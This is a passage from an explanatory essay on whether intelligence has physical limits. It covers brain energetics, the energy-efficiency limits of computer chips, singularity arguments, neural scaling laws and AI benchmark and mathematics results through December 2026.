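Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking removed this obstacle by letting our ancestors get more energy from the same food. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an updated version of Fox's article, she links fire to the growth of their brains from perhaps 40 billion to 86 billion neurons. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes this. The exponent 0.526 comes from ten non-human primate species that eat mostly plants, while early humans probably ate more meat and fat. On either account, a richer diet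 could support more neurons, so the food supply does not set a fixed physical limit.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) offers a more general explanation, that high intelligence is rare because it usually harms an animal's survival and reproduction more than it helps them. In evolutionary terms, he writes, "it is stupid to be smart". He finds it implausible that natural selection just needed a billion years to produce such a complicated organ, because vision and immune defences are also complicated but evolved faster and are common.

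An experiment on guppies supports the idea of a trade-off. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred some guppies for larger brains and others for smaller ones. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in size by about 9 percent. Females with larger brains did better in a test of telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. No physical limit had stopped their brains from growing. A guppy's brain is tiny, however, so we can learn little from the experiment about the delays and wiring problems of a brain the size of ours.

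The best evidence against the idea that human brains have reached a hard limit may be how much people differ. Some are far better than others at mathematics or languages, although their brains are similar in size and energy use. The average brain must therefore be some way below the best that neurons can do.

Wolpert's explanation and Fox's are compatible. Noise and wiring help determine how much energy and space each improvement takes, and natural selection determines whether the improvement is worth it. If so, brains would stop improving well before reaching a physical limit, and the stopping point would move whenever food became more plentiful or intelligence more useful.

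### Beyond the single brain

Few of these limits apply directly to other substrates. A computer has no ion channels and doesn't need to gather food, and its signals can travel at close to the speed of light. Fox points out that transistors also become unreliable when they get very small, but that engineers can switch to a new design, while evolution has to modify existing neurons. Communication also takes a lot of energy in computers. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

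People can also get around the physical limits of one brain by working together. Language lets them divide up a problem, and writing lets them store more than anyone could remember and build on the work of people who have died. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills more than 10,000 journal pages.

A group differs from a bigger brain, though, because its members exchange information much more slowly than the parts of a brain do. Speech carries about 39 bits a second. Around 200 million axons join the two halves of a human brain, and if each carried just one bit a second, the halves would exchange information about five million times faster than two people talking. Like very large computers, groups therefore do best on problems that they can split into parts. On other problems, they may do no better than their cleverest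 member.

Wolpert suspects that writing and technology have mainly enlarged the mental abilities people already had, rather than giving them entirely new kinds. He notes that all of human mathematics still consists of finite strings of symbols, much like ordinary language. But he expects new collective minds to surpass individual humans, just as the first multicellular organisms could do kinds of computation that single cells could not.

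## Are computers approaching a physical limit?

The best AI chips of 2026 perform about $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations per joule. Landauer's principle, which limits machines that erase bits, would allow roughly three million times as many, so computers are far from the limits that apply to every substrate. They may be much closer to the limits of conventional silicon, which could stop improving after another 100- to 200-fold gain in efficiency. Some writers argue that the limits of silicon, or a shortage of energy or good ideas, will stop AI before it far surpasses human intelligence.

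### From erased bits to arithmetic

Landauer's principle concerns erased bits, while chip makers report floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Davidson and colleagues convert one into the other in four steps:

1. At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase about $3 \times 10^{20}$ bits.
2. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it discards about 8. Intermediate steps discard a few more, and they round the total to 10.
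3. Dividing the first number by the second gives a limit of $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule.
4. They put the chips of early 2025 at about $10^{13}$ operations per joule, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The chips of 2026 hardly change this result. According to NVIDIA, its new Rubin chip performs $1.75 \times 10^{16}$ 8-bit operations a second, and 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power at roughly 1.8 kilowatts. That makes $9.7 \times 10^{12}$ operations per joule. A 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these chips would perform $7 \times 10^{12}$ operations per joule, based on NVIDIA's figures. The efficiency of leading chips has grown by about 40 percent a year, as Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports. At that pace, closing a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 45 years.

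The second step is the weakest, because even an efficient conventional circuit erases about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, not 10. With 512 erasures per operation, the limit falls to $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations per joule, and the remaining gap shrinks to 4.8 orders of magnitude. To erase only 10 bits, a circuit would have to undo most of its intermediate steps, which would make it a partly reversible computer.

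### What conventional chips can still gain

Nearly all of today's processors use a technology called CMOS, which represents bits by electric charge and turns most of the stored energy into heat when a bit changes. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far this technology can go. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

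$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

The first term is the energy needed to switch one transistor, $Q_S$, multiplied by the number of switches per operation, $N_T$. Landauer's minimum is too low for a reliable transistor, because heat would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues therefore allow between $3 \times 10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$ joules per switch, or about 10 to 350 times the minimum. A bare 4-bit multiplier has around 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. A real chip also needs circuits to control the multiplier, so Ho and colleagues use a range of 30 to 3,000 for $N_T$.

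In the second term, $C_L$ is a wire's capacitance per metre, $L$ its length, $N$ the number of wires that an operation charges, and $V$ the voltage. Transistors use less energy as they shrink, but a wire's capacitance per metre stays about the same, so wires account for a growing share of the total energy. Sending one bit across a present-day chip takes about 600 femtojoules ($6 \times 10^{-13}$ joules), while a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 150 femtojoules.

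Ho and colleagues conclude that CMOS can become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient than NVIDIA's H100 chip of 2022, with a median of about 200. They assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. Applying their median to Rubin gives the following:

| Precision | Rubin, operations per joule | Estimated CMOS limit | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ | 130 times |
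| 8-bit | $9.7 \times 10^{12}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 120 times |
| 4-bit | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ | 240 times |

Progress at a fixed precision has been slow. The H100 performed $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ 16-bit operations per joule, so Rubin is only 1.6 times as efficient after four years, whereas growth of 40 percent a year would have made it almost four times as efficient. Efficiency has improved more at 8 bits. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) gives gains per watt of 47 percent and then 83 percent over the last two generations, for a combined improvement of 2.7 times. Much of the recent improvement has come from computing with shorter numbers, which can't be shortened indefinitely.

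The CMOS limit applies to only one technology, and Ho and colleagues explicitly exclude reversible chips. It also leaves room for much more computation than is used today. If chips reached the median estimate and a single training run used as much energy as the whole world did in 2021, it could perform about $10^{35}$ 16-bit operations in a year, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

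### Better software and more energy

A computer can also achieve more by running better software. Davidson and colleagues count both hardware and software progress as "effective compute", so an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the operations counts for as much as doubling the hardware.

For software, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in a lifetime of learning. They guessed that GPT-6, then still a future model, would need $10^{29}$ operations of training. If its operations were as useful as a brain's, it would learn five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of possible improvement, for a total of 9 to 15, because brains are not perfect learners either. People spend little of their lives studying, much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing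 new, and evolution never searched systematically for the best learning algorithm. The estimate of how far software could surpass the brain is hard to check, because nobody has built a learner much more efficient than a brain.

AI chips use an estimated 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips roughly five orders of magnitude more electricity. Capturing all the Sun's light would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

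| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 (range 9 to 15) |
| Chips | about 2 with CMOS, about 6 near Landauer's limit |
| Energy and chip production | about 5 on Earth, about 14 with the whole Sun |

With chips near Landauer's limit, the total is about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They add that progress could slow long before it reaches these limits.

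Exponential growth would use up even this much room quickly. The power needed to train the leading models has been doubling every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If AI's total energy use also doubled every year, it would grow by the five orders of magnitude available on Earth in 17 years, and by all fourteen in 47. Growth at this rate must therefore end within decades, whether or not intelligence has a limit.

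### Must a superintelligence simulate brains?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that the energy supply already rules out a superintelligence made of present-day chips. They multiply four numbers:

$$E_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{brain}} \times f \times G \times s$$

- $E_{\text{brain}}$ is the power of a human brain, which they take to be 12 watts.
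- $f$ is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. They use $2.7 \times 10^{14}$.
- $G$ is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match. They use 8 million, supposing that 1 percent of humanity spends a tenth of its time planning and coordinating.
- $s$ is how far the machine has to surpass those people. They use 3, because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

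The product is $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ watts, several hundred thousand times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In a more optimistic version, the machine has to surpass only one person and computes a thousand times more efficiently. It then needs $10^{13}$ watts, about eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

The result depends almost entirely on $f$, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain, then correct for how slowly the simulation ran.

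Their arithmetic contains two errors. Eight hours is about 29,000 seconds, so the simulation ran about $3 \times 10^4$ times slower than a brain, not $3 \times 10^5$ times. And 2.7 gigawatts is about $2 \times 10^8$ times 12 watts, not $9 \times 10^8$ times. Correcting both makes $f$ about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$. The main estimate remains absurdly high, but the optimistic one drops to about 230 gigawatts. That is a fifth of American generating capacity, so a country could conceivably supply it.

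A more serious problem is the assumption behind $f$, that a machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. A supercomputer would need a lot of computation to simulate every electron in a pocket calculator, but it can add two numbers without running that simulation. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they say it must do the same amount of computation, and they rule out reducing that amount through clever programming. By their definition, a program that outperformed people with less computation would still not be as intelligent as a person.

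Carlsmith estimates that the right software could match a brain with $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, which leads to a very different answer. At Rubin's 8-bit efficiency, this would take between 1 watt and 10 kilowatts. Even the upper figure is only about 900 times the 12 watts that Stiefel and Coggan assume for a brain, and 8 million machines drawing 10 kilowatts each would need about 80 gigawatts.

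Stiefel and Coggan suggest that a machine built from large organic molecules might compute as efficiently as a brain, so even by their account the limit applies to silicon and not to intelligence. They do not claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle.

### Are chips running out of easy gains?

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, who specialises in running large models on small machines, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that discussions of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can) neglect the physical side of computing. A computer has to bring data together before it can combine them, and this takes time and energy. The larger a memory is, the further most of it must be from the processor. Present designs also keep memory and processor separate, so data must constantly travel between them, a problem known as the von Neumann bottleneck.

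Dettmers holds that chips stopped making general progress in performance for their price around 2018. Since then, designers have relied on improvements that can be made only once, such as using numbers with fewer bits and adding special circuits for multiplying matrices. Steady progress in AI, however, takes exponentially more resources. He concludes that progress will stall once these improvements run out.

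The slow improvement in 16-bit efficiency and the energy needed to move a bit across a chip both support part of this. But the date of 2018 looks too early. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year, and that NVIDIA's recent GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than its 2016 P100. Epoch measures performance in bit-operations, which count a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so shorter numbers alone cannot explain the gain.

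Data movement is improving too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that existing chips have a great deal of unused capacity. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of their hardware's theoretical performance, according to Plushcap's *Research POV*, a summary of the argument. Using the hardware fully would therefore increase performance by at most a factor of five. This gain could be made only once, so it would postpone a hardware limit without removing it.

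Dettmers's conclusion also requires that better software will not make up for slower progress in chips, and some of his own later work counts against this. *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how his lab told an AI agent to speed up its software for Apple computers and then left it to work alone. The resulting program runs a model with 35 billion parameters at 450 tokens a second, storing each parameter in about 1.5 bits instead of the usual 16, which cuts the memory needed to about a tenth. As Dettmers's argument would predict, a saving this large can't be repeated, since going from 1.5 bits to 1 would save only another third. But the hardware stayed the same throughout, and an AI system improved the software.

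### Good ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that AI will improve explosively even if the hardware allows it. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will improve at an accelerating rate until they surpass people by about as much as people surpass mice, and he stresses how much growth this requires. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

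Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but the amount of research needed for each improvement grew 18-fold.

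A simple model shows when harder ideas would prevent an explosion. Let $A$ be capability, $R$ the amount of research, and $\beta$ a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,R\,A^{-\beta}$$

If AI does the research, $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{1-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is less than 1, the growth rate rises over time. If $\beta$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $\beta$ is 2, capability rises by only the same amount each year, but it still rises without limit.

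The history of chips suggests that $\beta$ is low, about 0.2. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times while the research needed grew 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. Thorstad's own example would therefore permit accelerating growth if twice the computing capacity produced twice the research.

That condition is doubtful, because experiments and chip factories do not speed up just because computers do. Thorstad also objects to measuring intelligence by hardware. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies hardware capacity by 33 million, and he asks what it could mean for machines to have become 33 million times more intelligent. His case against an explosion is reasonable, but it concerns the rate of growth. He says his arguments do not show that an explosion is physically impossible.

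### What scaling laws say about diminishing returns

The best-measured diminishing returns in AI are the neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's predictions improve with its size and the amount of data it learns from. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

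$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats, and a token it was certain of adds nothing.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data.
- $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from the data. (These $A$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with the ones in the model of research.) They found $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.
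- $E$ is the irreducible loss, which they put at 1.69 nats per token.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of $1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16$, or about 1.94 nats. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation lowers it to 1.75. Each step roughly halves the part of the loss above $E$ but never removes it.

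$E$ measures how unpredictable the text is, so it is not a ceiling on intelligence. No predictor of fair coin tosses, however intelligent, can have an average loss below 0.69 nats, because the tosses contain nothing to learn. Written text is also partly unpredictable, since nobody can be sure, for example, which name a novelist will give to the next character. A different collection of texts would have a different $E$, and researchers can only estimate it by extending a fitted curve. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data reconstructed from the original graphs, they estimated $E$ at 1.82.

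A small reduction in loss can also correspond to a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult calculation, and a model goes from guessing among 1,000 equally likely answers to predicting the right one with certainty. Its average loss falls by only 0.0007 nats, which would be too small to see on most graphs.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, points out that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law, and not properties of the universe. He is warning people who expect the gains to continue, but the same point applies to the diminishing returns, since a better algorithm or better data can change the constants. Gwern's *Scaling hypothesis* sets out the opposing view that intelligence is little more than simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a very large scale.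 Hoffmann's formula can't settle this dispute because it predicts only loss, and not which abilities come with it.

### The record to December 2026

AI systems' test scores have risen very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem that no earlier system had solved. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 percent in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

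Tier 4 scores can rise by only another 2.4 points, so they must level off. That would not be evidence of a limit on intelligence, because scores on any test with a maximum mark level off once test-takers can answer nearly every question. Mathematicians' scores on a times-tables test, for example, would stop improving at about age ten, even though their mathematical ability continues to grow after that. Errors in the answer key can make scores level off even earlier, because some correct answers are marked wrong.

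Unsolved problems are a better guide at this level, because no answer key limits what a solver can achieve. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the early stages, so the proof shows what a person and a machine could do together. It is hard to reconcile with any limit that would keep such a partnership at the level of the best earlier mathematicians, but it is compatible with a much higher limit.

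Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance also falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, or 750 times less. If chip performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, better chips account for a factor of less than two. Nearly all of the rest must come from better models, more efficient software and lower profit margins.

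Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the same shift in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

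This changes the software estimate of Davidson and colleagues, who assumed $10^{29}$ operations for a model of roughly this generation. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations is two orders of magnitude above a human lifetime of learning, while their assumed figure is five above it. If such a model's operations are about as useful as a brain's, the same method leaves 6 to 12 orders of magnitude for software improvement instead of 9 to 15, because three have already been achieved. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, software would improve by nine orders of magnitude, the middle of the new range, in about 12 years.
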